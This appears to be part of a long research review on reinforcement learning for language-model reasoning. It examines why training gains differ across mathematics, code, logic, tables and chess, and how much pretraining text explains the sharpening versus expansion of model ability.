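The in-domain gains, on the diagonal, don't match how many written solutions each domain is assumed to have. Logic and tables gained the most, ahead of mathematics, and code gained barely more than simulation. Taken at face value, this contradicts the prediction.

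Cheng and colleagues base their own reading on the cross-domain gains. Averaging the five off-diagonal figures in each column, and doing the same with the task scores they report for the larger model, gives:

| Test domain | Accuracy before training, 7B (%) | In-domain gain, 7B | Mean cross-domain gain, 7B | In-domain gain, 32B | Mean cross-domain gain, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 30.7 | 17.0 | 10.6 | 27.9 | 24.4 |
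| Code | 49.8 | 9.3 | 4.2 | 15.5 | 12.2 |
| Science | 24.8 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| Logic | 11.5 | 25.4 | 2.5 | 27.4 | 5.1 |
| Simulation | 8.0 | 8.0 | 1.5 | 11.6 | 3.1 |
| Tables | 39.8 | 23.2 | 4.3 | 22.3 | 9.4 |

They conclude that mathematics, code and science improve readily with training from other domains, while logic, simulation and tables need training on their own problems. The mathematics results fit this well, but the code results don't, at least in the smaller model, where code gained no more from training in other domains than tables did.

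Code looks better when we measure the gain from training on other domains as a share of the gain from training on the domain itself. For the 7-billion-parameter model, that share is 62% in mathematics and 45% in code, but only 18% in tables, 19% in simulation and 10% in logic. For the larger model, it is 87% in mathematics and 78% in code, compared with 42% in tables, 27% in simulation and 19% in logic. In science, training on other domains worked better than training on science. By this measure, the grouping that Cheng and colleagues propose holds at both sizes.

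### Why sharpening predicts gains from unrelated training

Training on questions about tables raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH500 from 57.0% to 72.2%. Those questions involve some arithmetic but can't have taught the model much competition algebra, so it must already have been able to solve many of the problems it had been getting wrong.

The sharpening view can explain why training on almost any subject helps. A base model may be able to solve a problem but often guess, lose track of its reasoning or keep writing after it has finished. Rewarding correct answers in any subject makes careful, complete attempts more likely, which is as useful in algebra as in reading a table. If training mainly added new mathematics, the subject of the training problems would matter a great deal. When almost any subject helps, training has probably changed which of its existing solutions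 the model produces.

As the model trained on tables, its answers to table questions became shorter, yet its mathematics score still rose by 11.5 points, so the helpful habit isn't simply writing more.

Training in other domains could improve a model's mathematics even if the model learned all its mathematics from mathematical text. The outside training may only make the model more likely to use what it already knows. By the same reasoning, a domain with little coverage should gain little from outside training, because the model has little relevant knowledge to use.

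In the smaller model, the rest of the in-domain gain is about 23 points in logic and 19 in tables, against 6 in mathematics and 5 in code. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model gained new skill in logic, simulation and tables, but it may instead have had an existing approach that only the right kind of problem brings out. The base model already answered about 40% of the table questions correctly, so ordinary sharpening had many correct answers to reinforce there.

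### Starting scores and answer formats

Domain averages hide large differences between tests. The 7-billion-parameter model's in-domain gains were again largest on tasks where its starting accuracy was in the middle range, as expected. Five tasks that began between 28% and 57% (ordering puzzles, AMC, MultiHiertt, HiTab and MATH500) gained between 17 and 32 points. HumanEval and MBPP, two tests of short Python functions, began above 65% and gained 12 and 9 points. AIME, LiveCodeBench, ARC-AGI and CodeI/O began below 11% and gained between 6 and 12 points.

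So part of the difference between domains comes from which tests represent them. People have written a great many solutions to AIME problems, yet the model's AIME score rose less than its score on program-generated ordering puzzles. The AIME score also started much lower.

Two tasks don't fit the hump. The Zebra puzzle gained far more than its starting score would suggest. SuperGPQA, a collection of graduate-level questions, began at 24.8% and gained only 3.7 points from science training, less than from any other domain. The score is based on 200 questions and has a standard error of about three points, so the order of the training domains means little. Still, none of the six single-domain runs produced a large gain on SuperGPQA, perhaps because many of its questions depend on facts that practice at reasoning doesn't supply.

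A low starting score can also have little to do with ability. The 32-billion-parameter base model scored 46.9% on MATH500, ten points below the model a quarter of its size. The larger model is unlikely to be worse at mathematics, and it probably lost points because of how it formatted its answers. Training on any of the six domains could fix the formatting, which may be one reason its mathematics score rose by 21 to 27 points after training on each of the five other domains.

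Cheng and colleagues anticipated the problem, so they trained every model past the initial phase of learning to follow instructions, used the same prompt throughout, and repeated the experiment at both sizes. These precautions make it fair to compare one trained model with another. But poor formatting still lowers the base model's score, and every gain is measured from that score.

### The Zebra puzzle

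A Zebra puzzle gives clues about, say, a row of houses and asks for a complete grid of who lives where, drinks what and keeps which pet. Logic training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 4.1% to 42.2%, the largest gain on any task. Training on mathematics, code, science or tables left the score at 4.1%, and training on simulation raised it to 4.7%. The test gives partial credit, so 42.2% is not the share of puzzles solved.

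The result counts against the expectation that gains will be small wherever written solutions are scarce. Books and websites explain classic Zebra puzzles, but Guru uses large generated ones with at least ten objects and five attributes.

Cheng and colleagues also trained models on the full Guru collection and compared their pass@k with that of the base models, up to 256 attempts. On AIME, the curves for the 7-billion-parameter models crossed at 64 attempts, the pattern Yue and colleagues had found. On Zebra, the curves did not cross at either model size. The smaller trained model levelled off at around 32 attempts, while the larger one was still improving at 256. Cheng and colleagues take the Zebra results as evidence that training extended what the models could do.

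The contrast between the two tasks is not clear-cut. On AIME, the curves for the 32-billion-parameter models never crossed either, so the sign of mere sharpening disappeared with scale in the domain that supposedly has the most written solutions. The curves also depend on the sampling settings. At each step, the models chose only among the most likely tokens that together made up 70% of the probability, which excludes many of a base model's rarer solutions. Looser settings raised pass@k at large k, and Cheng and colleagues advise caution in reading these curves as a limit on ability.

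The model may also have learned a narrow skill. One generator produced both the training and the test puzzles from a fixed set of clue types. A model that finds a working procedure can reuse it, and each success strengthens it. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' threshold depended on the number of successes with a skill across a whole run, and a repeated template makes those successes easier to accumulate. On ARC-AGI, where every puzzle has its own rule, the same logic training raised the score only from 2.5% to 8.5%.

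It is less clear how training got started, because a model that earns 4.1% with partial credit can hardly ever complete a whole grid, so an all-or-nothing reward should give it very little to learn from. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Can One Domain Help Others?* when they trained a Qwen2.5 model of the same size on grid puzzles from the website Logic Puzzle Baron. Training collapsed with an all-or-nothing reward, but it worked when they rewarded the fraction of cells the model filled in correctly, because some failed attempts could then score higher than others. Partial scoring can therefore make up for missing complete solutions, which weakens the link between coverage and gain.

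Li and colleagues also tested their models on a public set of Zebra puzzles and got very different results from Guru's. The base model scored 0.27%. Training on grid puzzles raised its score to 34.6%, but training on code raised it to 31.2% and on competition mathematics to 21.5%. The instruction-tuned version, which had received none of this training, already scored 31.5%.

Much of that gain must have come from formatting, because one of the trained models scored 30.7% with the prompt template used in training and 0.56% with Qwen's usual template. Formatting may not explain Guru's result to the same degree, since its puzzles are larger and training in other domains didn't raise the smaller model's score on them. But a score that stays at exactly 4.1% through four different kinds of training looks more like the test's floor than a measure of ability. In the 32-billion-parameter model, training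 in other domains raised the Zebra score from 0.2% to between 3.5% and 12.7%, while logic training raised it to 44.3%.

### Transfer in two other studies

Li and colleagues' main experiment crossed mathematics, code and puzzles. With both of their datasets for mathematics and both for puzzles, the average gains for the base model were:

| Trained on | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
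| Mathematics | +25.0 | −3.2 | +13.4 |
| Code | −3.3 | +6.5 | +13.5 |
| Puzzles | +7.0 | +3.9 | +52.9 |

Training on a domain's own problems again helped most with puzzles. Training on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which some speakers always tell the truth and others always lie, raised accuracy on them from 17.9% to 94.3%. Training on Countdown, a number game that Li and colleagues count as mathematics, raised accuracy from 1.05% to 76.6%. The base model did badly at Countdown partly because it ignored the rule to use every number exactly once.

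Puzzles gained the most from training in other domains and mathematics gained very little, which appears to reverse Guru's order. This apparent reversal comes largely from the near-zero starting scores on Zebra and Countdown. On MATH500 alone, puzzle training raised the base model's score from 56.4% to between 67.6% and 69.0%, in line with Guru. Code training lowered it to 50.8%, which Li and colleagues attribute to inconsistent formatting that kept the checker from extracting answers.

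Scores on code were also erratic. After training on competition mathematics, the base model's score rose from 70.1% to 82.0% on HumanEval but fell from 64.8% to 39.2% on MBPP. Both benchmarks test short Python functions, so a real change in programming ability would be unlikely to move the scores in opposite directions. Small cross-domain gains in code are therefore weak evidence that a model lacks hidden coding ability.

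A later experiment found a very large transfer from mathematics to code. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on sets of 5,000 problems or prompts, changing only their source and how the reward worked. Training on school competition mathematics raised the model's score on the HumanEval coding benchmark by 24.4 points, from 58.5% to 82.9%, though the problem set contained almost no programming. Training on web questions from many subjects raised it by 25.7 points.

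Training on ordinary chat prompts raised it by 23.8. Yin and colleagues scored the replies to these prompts with a reward model, a network trained on human preferences that rates a whole reply without seeing a correct answer. The same training raised MATH500 from 71.6% to 79.2%, almost matching the 79.8% from training on mathematics problems with a strict checker. A thousand chat prompts were enough for most of the improvement on both tests.

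This is one of the clearest cases of gains from almost any training data. Gains in mathematics and programming did not require prompts about either subject or a check on the answers. This favours sharpening as the explanation for both subjects. At least for short runs on small models, it also counts against the idea that their gains are large because answers are easy to check, although a reward model may have learned something about correctness from preference data.

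When Yin and colleagues instead fine-tuned the same base model on 5,000 written solutions to mathematics problems, its AIME score rose from 7.7% to 14.8%, but its MATH500 score fell from 71.6% to 65.8%. The model evidently didn't need more written solutions at this stage to do better on MATH500, since reinforcement learning raised that score without additional ones.

On MATH500, mathematics training improved the model's reasoning as well as its formatting. Yin and colleagues sorted the errors and found that training cut faulty reasoning from 26.6% of answers to 19.6%, while only 1.8% of the base model's answers had reasoned correctly but used the wrong format. Formatting probably explains more of the gain in code. The 8-billion-parameter base model scored just 32.9% on HumanEval, far below the 4-billion-parameter one, and mathematics training raised its score to 87.2%. Mathematics training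 would not improve a model that much if it could barely program, so the base model probably often wrote code in a form that the test couldn't use.

In Guru, by contrast, mathematics training raised HumanEval only from 72.6% to 74.4%. The difficulty of the problems seems to account for much of the difference. Cheng and colleagues separately trained the 7-billion-parameter model on either their usual, harder selection of mathematics problems or an unfiltered mixture. The harder selection produced a higher score on AIME (21.7% against 15.8%) but a lower one on HumanEval (73.1% against 82.3%). Code's weak result in the matrix may therefore be due as much to the choice of mathematics problems as to code itself.

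### Whether pretraining exposure explains the pattern

Cheng and colleagues did not count how much text of each kind their models had read, but inferred it from general descriptions of how developers train such models. On their project page, they write only that the transfer to mathematics, code and science is "possibly due to" exposure. In *What reinforcement learning can teach language models about reasoning* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where part of the team works, Cheng says of the difference between mathematics and logic, "We assume that this is because math is heavily pretrained".

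The assumption is reasonable for mathematics and generated puzzles. It is harder to apply to tables, which are common in financial and statistical documents, and to simulation, since the model has certainly read a lot of Python. Code training improved simulation by only 1.5 points. If that lack of transfer is real, it suggests that reading programs does not replace reading step-by-step accounts of how they run. But CodeI/O has 200 test questions, so 1.5 points is three questions, and the base model answered 8% of the questions correctly.

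Cheng and colleagues also selected problems differently across domains. In every domain, they removed problems that a stronger model, Qwen3-30B, never solved in sixteen attempts. In mathematics, they also removed many that it solved easily. In science, they kept only problems that it solved much more often than a weaker model did. A related model could therefore already solve the 3,000 logic puzzles, so the gain from training on them is weak evidence about puzzles that model could not solve.

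Another weakness is how Cheng and colleagues chose which version of each model to report. They tested each run every ten training steps and kept the version with the best average on the same 13 tasks that appear in the results, which inflates scores somewhat. This method also favours versions that do well outside their training domain over those that are best inside it, so it should narrow the gap between in-domain and cross-domain gains. It therefore cannot explain why that gap is so wide in logic and tables.

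The figures above come from the June 2025 preprint. Cheng and colleagues revised the lead of their final models over comparable open ones from 7.9 and 6.7 points to 7.3 and 7.8 when they published the study at NeurIPS later that year. The published abstract also omits the preprint's claims that the pattern follows pretraining exposure and that training probably creates new skills in the rarer domains. It mentions only "several key aspects affecting cross-domain transferability". Testing whether exposure is the cause would require changing a model's pretraining data while keeping the later training the same.

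## Experiments that change the pretraining text

Cheng and colleagues had to infer what was in Qwen's pretraining text. Other researchers control the text themselves by pretraining a model from scratch, or by training an existing one on more text, and then apply the same reinforcement learning to each version. Because pretraining is expensive, most of the models have around a billion parameters or fewer. Nearly all of the experiments concern mathematics or chess.

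### Ten billion more tokens of mathematics

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics and most of the rest filtered web pages. It then used GRPO to train each of several copies, saved at different points during pretraining, on mathematics problems. This direct training improved results on MATH, the competition problems from which MATH500 is drawn, but never matched the usual sequence of SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

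They tried two remedies. In one, they enlarged the model to 4 billion parameters and pretrained it on the same 50 billion tokens. In the other, they kept the model at 1 billion parameters and added about 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text. The larger model scored higher than the original before and after reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning improved it no more than it had improved the original. The small model with the extra text gained substantially more than either, and direct training now did as well as SFT. By the usual estimate, in which computation grows with parameters times tokens, the extra text increased pretraining computation by about 20%, while the larger model quadrupled it.

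The problems, the checker and the training method stayed the same, so this is good evidence that pretraining text affects the later gain. It is weaker evidence that mathematics text in particular matters, because the model with the extra text was also trained on 20% more text in total, and Bansal and colleagues did not train another model on ten billion extra tokens on other subjects.

A similar comparison exists for scores before reinforcement learning. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the open model whose design and data Bansal and colleagues borrowed. Its developers took a 7-billion-parameter model that had already read 4 trillion tokens, mostly web pages, and continued its pretraining on several different mixtures of 50 billion tokens. They then tested it on 200 school word problems from GSM8K:

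| Extra text | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5 |
| The same mixture as before | 27.0 |
| Filtered web pages, code and reference works | 28.5 |
| Filtered web pages and instruction data | 46.0 |
| Filtered web pages and mathematics | 52.0 |
| Filtered web pages, mathematics and instruction data | 46.5 |

Training on more of the old mixture made no difference, so ten billion tokens of ordinary web text would probably not have helped Bansal and colleagues' model much. Training on mathematics nearly doubled the score. Instruction data, which was mainly questions and answers on many subjects, helped almost as much, so part of the benefit may come from seeing a question followed by an answer. With only 200 problems, the gap between 46% and 52% could be chance.

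The final recipe had an even larger effect on the smallest model in the family. After training on 4 trillion tokens, the 1-billion-parameter model solved 3.3% of GSM8K problems. Training on another 50 billion tokens from a mixture rich in mathematics, about 1% as much text, raised its score to 43.8% without any reinforcement learning. The total amount of text a model is trained on is therefore a poor guide to its ability in one subject.

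### Who wrote the extra text

Bansal and colleagues list the sources of their added mathematics. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the next model in the same family, explains how its developers made them:

| Source | Tokens (billions) | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| CraneMath | 5.62 | Web mathematics that a language model rewrote |
| MegaMatt | 1.73 | Web mathematics that a language model rewrote |
| TinyMATH Mind | 0.90 | Synthetic solutions in the form of conversations |
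| TinyMATH PoT | 0.24 | Synthetic solutions in the form of programs |

The list adds up to about 8.5 billion tokens, short of the stated ten billion. Language models wrote all of the listed text. About 87% of it restates pages that mostly came from people, and the other 13% is newly generated solutions to MATH-style problems. The original 50 billion tokens also included synthetic mathematics, since *2 OLMo 2 Furious* describes much of the specialised part of that mixture as synthetic.

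In mathematics, the largest measured effect of pretraining text on later gains comes from text that models wrote or rewrote, so the premise that model-written text does not replace human text as a source of coverage is wrong as stated. A weaker version, that model-written text still depends on human text, holds because the rewriting models worked from human web pages and were presumably pretrained on many human solutions.

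The list also doesn't show how many worked solutions the extra text contained. Only the two TinyMATH sets are described as solutions. A rewritten web page might be a solved exercise, a lecture on group theory or a forum thread about notation. Bansal and colleagues varied the amount of mathematics a model was trained on, and the number of worked solutions presumably rose with it, but nobody counted them.

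### How little is enough to start

On the easier GSM8K problems, reinforcement learning worked much earlier in pretraining than most researchers had assumed. After 4 billion tokens, it raised single-attempt accuracy from about 2% to about 18%. By 10 billion tokens, reinforcement learning alone matched the single-attempt accuracy of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, even though it used no written solutions to those problems after pretraining.

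Bansal and colleagues put eight solved examples in each base model's prompt because the base models could not reliably follow instructions without them. The trained models received no examples. The low starting score is therefore probably due more to weak mathematics than to misunderstanding the format.

The 18% comes from a successful run. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, the outcome depended on the random seed, the arbitrary number that determines the random choices in training. In one unsuccessful run at 4 billion tokens, the training reward climbed almost exactly as in the successful run. But on held-out problems, the model earned little beyond the 0.1-point reward for a correctly formatted answer, and its pass@32 on GSM8K fell. From 10 billion tokens onwards, this dependence on the seed disappeared.

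This sensitivity to luck is expected near a threshold of successes like the one Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues measured. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, about 48% of groups of 32 attempts would contain a correct one, but only 15% of groups of eight would. Bansal and colleagues used groups of 32, which helps explain how training could start from so little.

More attempts did not raise final accuracy, though. A separate experiment with the 1-billion-parameter model compared 5 attempts per problem with 64, on one set of problems the model solved fairly often and another it solved at most 8 times in 64. With 64 attempts, the model reached similar accuracy after fewer problems but usually needed more computation.

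Rahman and colleagues chose graph puzzles because they are rare in pretraining text, and found that their models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters solved none of them in 16 attempts per puzzle. A model with a 5% chance of solving a puzzle would get at least one correct answer in 16 attempts more than half the time, so solving none suggests very low coverage. The researchers left these models out of the graph experiments because there would have been no correct answers for reinforcement learning to reinforce.

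This fits what the sharpening view predicts for a rare domain, but model size may also explain it. Rahman and colleagues found graph puzzles that the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B could solve. It belongs to the same family as one of the failing models, and its extra training was also in mathematics. With eight training puzzles, it gained 19.8 points on a task called Largest Island and 8.3 on another called Quantum Lock. A larger model evidently improved more after training on similar text. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, larger models started with higher scores but did not gain more. When the starting score is zero, however, size may determine whether a model improves at all.

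Rahman and colleagues also kept only training problems that a model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts. Their gains therefore come from training on problems that a model could already sometimes solve. The filter left at most 882 graph puzzles for the larger Qwen model and 256 for a Llama model of similar size.

There is no single minimum number of tokens. As Bansal and colleagues summarise it, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, by Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), relates the minimum to the base model's basic skills and the difficulty of the training problems. Bansal and colleagues' own results are consistent with this, since the number of tokens that was enough for school word problems was not enough for competition problems.

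### A dose-response curve in chess

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured the relationship more finely by switching to chess. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from the website Lichess, with no English text and a vocabulary of only 81 tokens. Each move is written as four tokens: the piece, its starting square, its destination and any special feature such as check.

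They next fine-tuned the models on chess puzzles, then trained them with GRPO on other puzzles. Each puzzle has one correct line of play, and the model earned a reward of 1 only if it found every move. They ran reinforcement learning on models of four sizes, from 20 to 680 million parameters, with 8 to 11 levels of pretraining at each size.

Over the range they studied, accuracy at one attempt followed a simple rule:

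score = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref).

Here *L* is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts moves in games it has not seen. *N* is the number of parameters, *T* is the number of pretraining tokens, and *C* is the amount of computation used for reinforcement learning. C_ref is a fixed reference value of *C*, and f(L) is the model's score when *C* equals C_ref. The slope g is the number of points the model gains from each tenfold increase in *C*.

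Pretraining on more games gave a model a better start and made each later round of reinforcement learning more productive. Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after reinforcement learning, and this rank correlation strengthened from 0.93 to 0.99 as the amount of reinforcement learning grew. The slope of improvement during reinforcement learning rose with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, with a correlation of 0.84. In a fit that included both tokens and parameters, tokens had about twice the weight of parameters.

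Because the relationship is logarithmic, going from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens adds as much to the slope as going from 10 billion to 100 billion. If this holds more widely, a domain with twice as much text as another should have only a slightly steeper slope, and the difference would matter much only if the domain had ten or a hundred times as much text.

Shen and colleagues call the law a local trend. They fitted it to puzzles of medium difficulty. On the easiest puzzles, the strongest models gained little because their scores were already nearly perfect, as the hump-shaped curve would suggest. The training runs were also too short to show where each model's performance would level off.

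To see whether language models behave the same way, they pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on up to 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from a corpus of web mathematics, and saved 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens. They then gave each checkpoint the same fine-tuning on written solutions and the same reinforcement learning on 24,900 problems. As before, lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after reinforcement learning, and the slope rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens.

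In both cases, the experimenters changed how much text a model was trained on and kept the kind of text nearly constant. The curves therefore show that the amount matters, but they can't show which feature of the text is responsible.

### Moves without explanations

The chess corpus contains moves and results but no explanations. Shen and colleagues' models still gained more from reinforcement learning the more of these games they were pretrained on, which is some evidence that pretraining text can help without explanations.

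This is a problem for the premise that coverage comes from worked solutions. However, a list of moves gives every decision that led to the result. When a player finds a winning combination during a game, the record contains the kind of line that solves a puzzle. The nearest equivalent in mathematics would be a solution with all the formulas but no words. The premise could be revised to say that a model needs examples of the intermediate steps but not the commentary.

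The models learned to reason at length before moving, but from examples generated by software rather than written by people. For each of 33,000 puzzles, a 200-million-parameter model trained only on games proposed eight first moves and played each one out several times. Shen and colleagues' program merged these lines into a tree and wrote the tree out branch by branch. A checker such as the chess engine Stockfish then picked the best line as the final answer. Fine-tuning on these traces taught the models to list possible continuations and then choose one.

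So bare moves, a search procedure and a reliable checker together produced worked solutions that nobody had written. In this respect, chess supports the rival explanation that easy checking matters most. Models fine-tuned on answers alone were more accurate at one attempt, but at 200 and 680 million parameters, models fine-tuned on traces solved more puzzles within 16 attempts, especially among the harder ones.

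Chess is an unusually favourable case because it has exact rules and a near-perfect checker, and a solver needs no knowledge of the outside world. Shen and colleagues warn against reading their figures as predictions for language models.

### Which records of reasoning help

Rahman and colleagues tested the effect of the kind of text more directly, in language models. They studied "weak supervision", meaning reinforcement learning with very few problems, with partly wrong answer keys, or with a reward computed from the model's own outputs. Llama models did badly under these conditions. To find out what the models lacked, the team took three versions of Llama-3.2-3B: the base model, the base model after continued pretraining on mathematics, and the standard instruction-tuned model. They fine-tuned each version in two ways on the same problems, once with explicit reasoning traces and once with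 final solutions only.

Fine-tuning on traces was necessary. It made the models' steps support their answers more often and allowed them to improve on new problems under all three kinds of weak supervision. Fine-tuning on final solutions failed, and continued pretraining strengthened the effect of fine-tuning on traces but could not replace it.

Taken at face value, this supports the view that text about a subject helps little without records of reasoning. But traces helped Llama more than final solutions did, and a final solution without its trace resembles a textbook solution, with the false starts removed. If that reading is right, the records that helped most are ones that people rarely publish and that reasoning models produce in bulk. The number of human worked solutions on the web would then be a poor measure of the useful material.

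The result is also specific to weak supervision. It doesn't show that traces are necessary when a developer has thousands of problems and a correct answer key, and Bansal and colleagues' direct training on GSM8K worked without fine-tuning on traces.

Written solutions had one advantage over reinforcement learning in Bansal and colleagues' experiments. Their training set contains an average of 23 solutions to each problem. SFT on one solution per problem scored lower than direct reinforcement learning at a single attempt and roughly the same at 8 and 32 attempts. SFT on all the solutions scored higher than reinforcement learning at 8 and 32 attempts. Having several solutions to the same problem seems to widen the range of approaches a model can produce.

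Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) isolated this effect of variety in *Select and Improve*. They changed the fine-tuning data, which they controlled completely, rather than the pretraining text. Their problems use arithmetic modulo 11, with code names in place of the numbers so that a model can't rely on familiar sums. In an evaluation problem, the model is given a starting number and has to find the result of a chain of additions and multiplications. In an inversion problem, it is given the result and has to find the starting number. The model can work through the chain forwards, which suits evaluation, or backwards, which suits inversion.

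They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,048 solutions to problems with two to five steps. Then they trained it with GRPO on problems with six to nine steps. Only the method used in the written solutions differed:

| Method in the written solutions | Accuracy after fine-tuning, 2–5 steps | Accuracy after reinforcement learning, 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | about 80% | about 60% |
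| Backwards only | about 80% | about 50% |
| Either, chosen at random | about 80% | at least 95% |

All three models had read the same number of solutions and started at about the same accuracy, but one ended with much higher accuracy. It had been picking its method at random, and reinforcement learning taught it to match the method to the problem. The other two had no second method to switch to. The forwards-only model stayed at about 60% overall while solving nearly all evaluation problems, which implies about 20% on inversion problems. Guessing among eleven answers would give 9%, so many of its correct inversion answers may have been lucky guesses, with little useful reasoning to reinforce.

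Previous experiments found that reinforcement learning converges on one strategy from a model's earlier training. Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that it can also keep several and use each on the problems it suits, though they saw no new strategy emerge. For the sharpening argument, this means that neither the number of worked solutions nor the starting accuracy is enough to predict a gain. A few thousand solutions that use several methods may help more than ten thousand that all use the same one.

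*Olmo 3* reports a similar comparison in a setting closer to ordinary pretraining. Two early base models went through the same reinforcement learning but had trained on different mixtures of text in the stage just before it. The model with too little reasoning data in its mixture never learned to write longer answers, backtrack or check its work. Such behaviour apparently depends on examples in the text, though it had seemed to arise from reinforcement learning alone.

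### Qwen, Llama and random rewards

Researchers most often compare pretraining histories by comparing Qwen with Llama, because the two families respond so differently to the same training. Rahman and colleagues treat the difference as a stand-in for exposure to mathematics. Their smallest runs, with eight mathematics problems, gave these gains by the time the training reward levelled off:

| Model | Steps until the reward levelled off | MATH500 | AMC | Hard science problems |
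|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 18.7 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 12.7 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 3.9 |

The contrast with Llama is large but hard to interpret. Llama-3.2-3B has twice as many parameters as the Qwen models here, was trained on about 9 trillion tokens rather than their 18 trillion, and had already been instruction-tuned. The two Qwen models make a better comparison because they share a design and differ mainly in that one was trained on a further trillion tokens of mathematics. That model took longer to exhaust its eight problems and gained more on AMC, the harder of the two mathematics tests. It gained slightly less on MATH500, possibly because it had less room to improve.

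Extra mathematics also helped in science. When Rahman and colleagues trained on eight science problems instead, the mathematics version of Qwen gained 14.5 points on the hard science problems, and the general version gained 6.4. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the gains were 16.9 and 13.3 points. This is unsurprising, since science problems often require calculation, but it counts against the premise that coverage helps only within its own domain, because a field with few worked solutions can benefit from those in a neighbouring field.

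Qwen's pretraining also raises doubts about what its gains mean. The gains that Shao and colleagues (2025) reported from random or incorrect rewards appeared in some model families and not in others. One interpretation is that any reward pushes the model towards useful habits it picked up in pretraining. Another is that the model had already seen the test problems, and almost any training brought back the memorised answers. If so, a large gain in mathematics would reflect exposure to the test itself rather than to worked solutions in general.

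Qwen's corpus is closed, but *Olmo 3* tests for leaks in a model whose pretraining text is known to its developers. They removed overlaps between the pretraining text, the training problems and the tests, and then trained the base model on mathematics with random rewards. Scores stayed flat or fell. With correct rewards, accuracy on AIME rose sharply over the first couple of hundred steps and slowly after that.

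So large gains in mathematics do not require a leaked test. The control doesn't prove that leaks explain the Qwen results, since Olmo and Qwen differ in many other ways. But much of the evidence on differences between domains, including Guru's, comes from Qwen models, and the size of their mathematics gains is somewhat suspect until someone repeats the experiments on a model with a known corpus.

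### Expansion from a weak start

In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, direct reinforcement learning raised accuracy at one attempt (pass@1) and also substantially raised pass@32 on GSM8K, which they call expansion. When they first fine-tuned the same model on written solutions (SFT), that step raised pass@32, and reinforcement learning then lowered it slightly while still improving pass@1. They conclude that the sharpening Yue and colleagues observed comes from the SFT stage that usually precedes reinforcement learning.

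They explain this by noting that SFT had already trained the model on solutions to the same problems, which left few new ones for reinforcement learning to find. Yet Yue and colleagues also found the crossover in models trained directly from Qwen's base versions. Those base models were much stronger than the small model and already solved nearly all of MATH500 within 256 attempts. Long pretraining with plenty of mathematics may have the same effect as SFT had on the small model, leaving as little room for improvement at high numbers of attempts.

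Thirty-two attempts is also a small number for testing whether a model can solve a problem at all. Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time and training raises that to 10%. Pass@32 rises from 28% to 97%, even though the model could already solve the problem. A rise in pass@32 is therefore compatible with sharpening in the broad sense when the model starts out very weak.

Shen and colleagues could look more closely, because at each position they could estimate the probability a model gave to every legal move. In the largest models, reinforcement learning hardly changed the share of puzzles solved within 16 attempts, and more pretraining often raised it further for the same computation. They also tested whether training simply exaggerates existing preferences, by fitting

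π_RL(a | s) ∝ π_SFT(a | s)^α,

where π(a | s) is the probability of move *a* in position *s*, and α above 1 means sharper preferences. The fitted α rose during training, so the models did sharpen on average, but the formula fitted only moderately well and α varied a great deal between positions.

On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. It also more often strengthened a wrong favourite, which helps explain why the share of puzzles solved within 16 attempts hardly changed. Shen and colleagues present the correct moves raised from low probability as evidence that training does more than sharpen the model's existing preferences. But a move with a 4% probability turns up about once in 25 tries, so the model could already produce many of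 these moves, though rarely.

### From one domain to several

Within mathematics and within chess, pretraining on more relevant text leads to larger gains from the same reinforcement learning. Ease of checking can't explain this, because the checker was identical for every version of a model. This is the best evidence so far that the pretraining text itself affects how much a model improves.

It is much harder to use these results to explain differences between domains. Comparing mathematics with law would require knowing how much a token of each helps a model, and the relative benefit changes with the amount of text, even between chess and ordinary language. In the standard formula for pretraining loss, the part that depends on the amount of data shrinks in proportion to 1/T^β, where T is the number of training tokens. Shen and colleagues measured β at 0.68 for chess, against a published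 value of about 0.28 for language. Ten times more text therefore divides that part of the loss by nearly five in chess and by about two in language. The same number of tokens may be plenty in one domain and too few in another.

Raw counts also fail to single out mathematics. *Olmix* (2026) lists the number of tokens on each topic in a large filtered web corpus:

| Topic | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|
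| Politics | 611 |
| Science, mathematics and technology | 427 |
| Health | 393 |
| Finance and business | 310 |
| Games | 230 |
| Crime and law | 170 |

There is almost as much text about health as about science, mathematics and technology combined, and there is more about politics than about either of those categories. Law has about 40% as much text as the scientific category. On the logarithmic scale of Shen and colleagues' curves, the gap between law and science is less than a third of the range they covered in mathematics. If the amount of text on a subject determined the gain, medicine should improve about as much as science, and law only somewhat less.

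Worked solutions may be far more unevenly spread than general text, but nobody has measured this. The experiments with traces and with forwards and backwards solutions suggest that the form and variety of worked solutions matter at least as much as their number, so a simple count is even harder to interpret.

These experiments also didn't vary how easy the answers were to check. They all used problems with a single correct answer, so they showed the effect of text only where checking was already easy. The effect of text might depend on the quality of the checker. A good checker might produce a large gain from a modest amount of text, as it did in chess, and a poor one might produce little gain even from a large amount.

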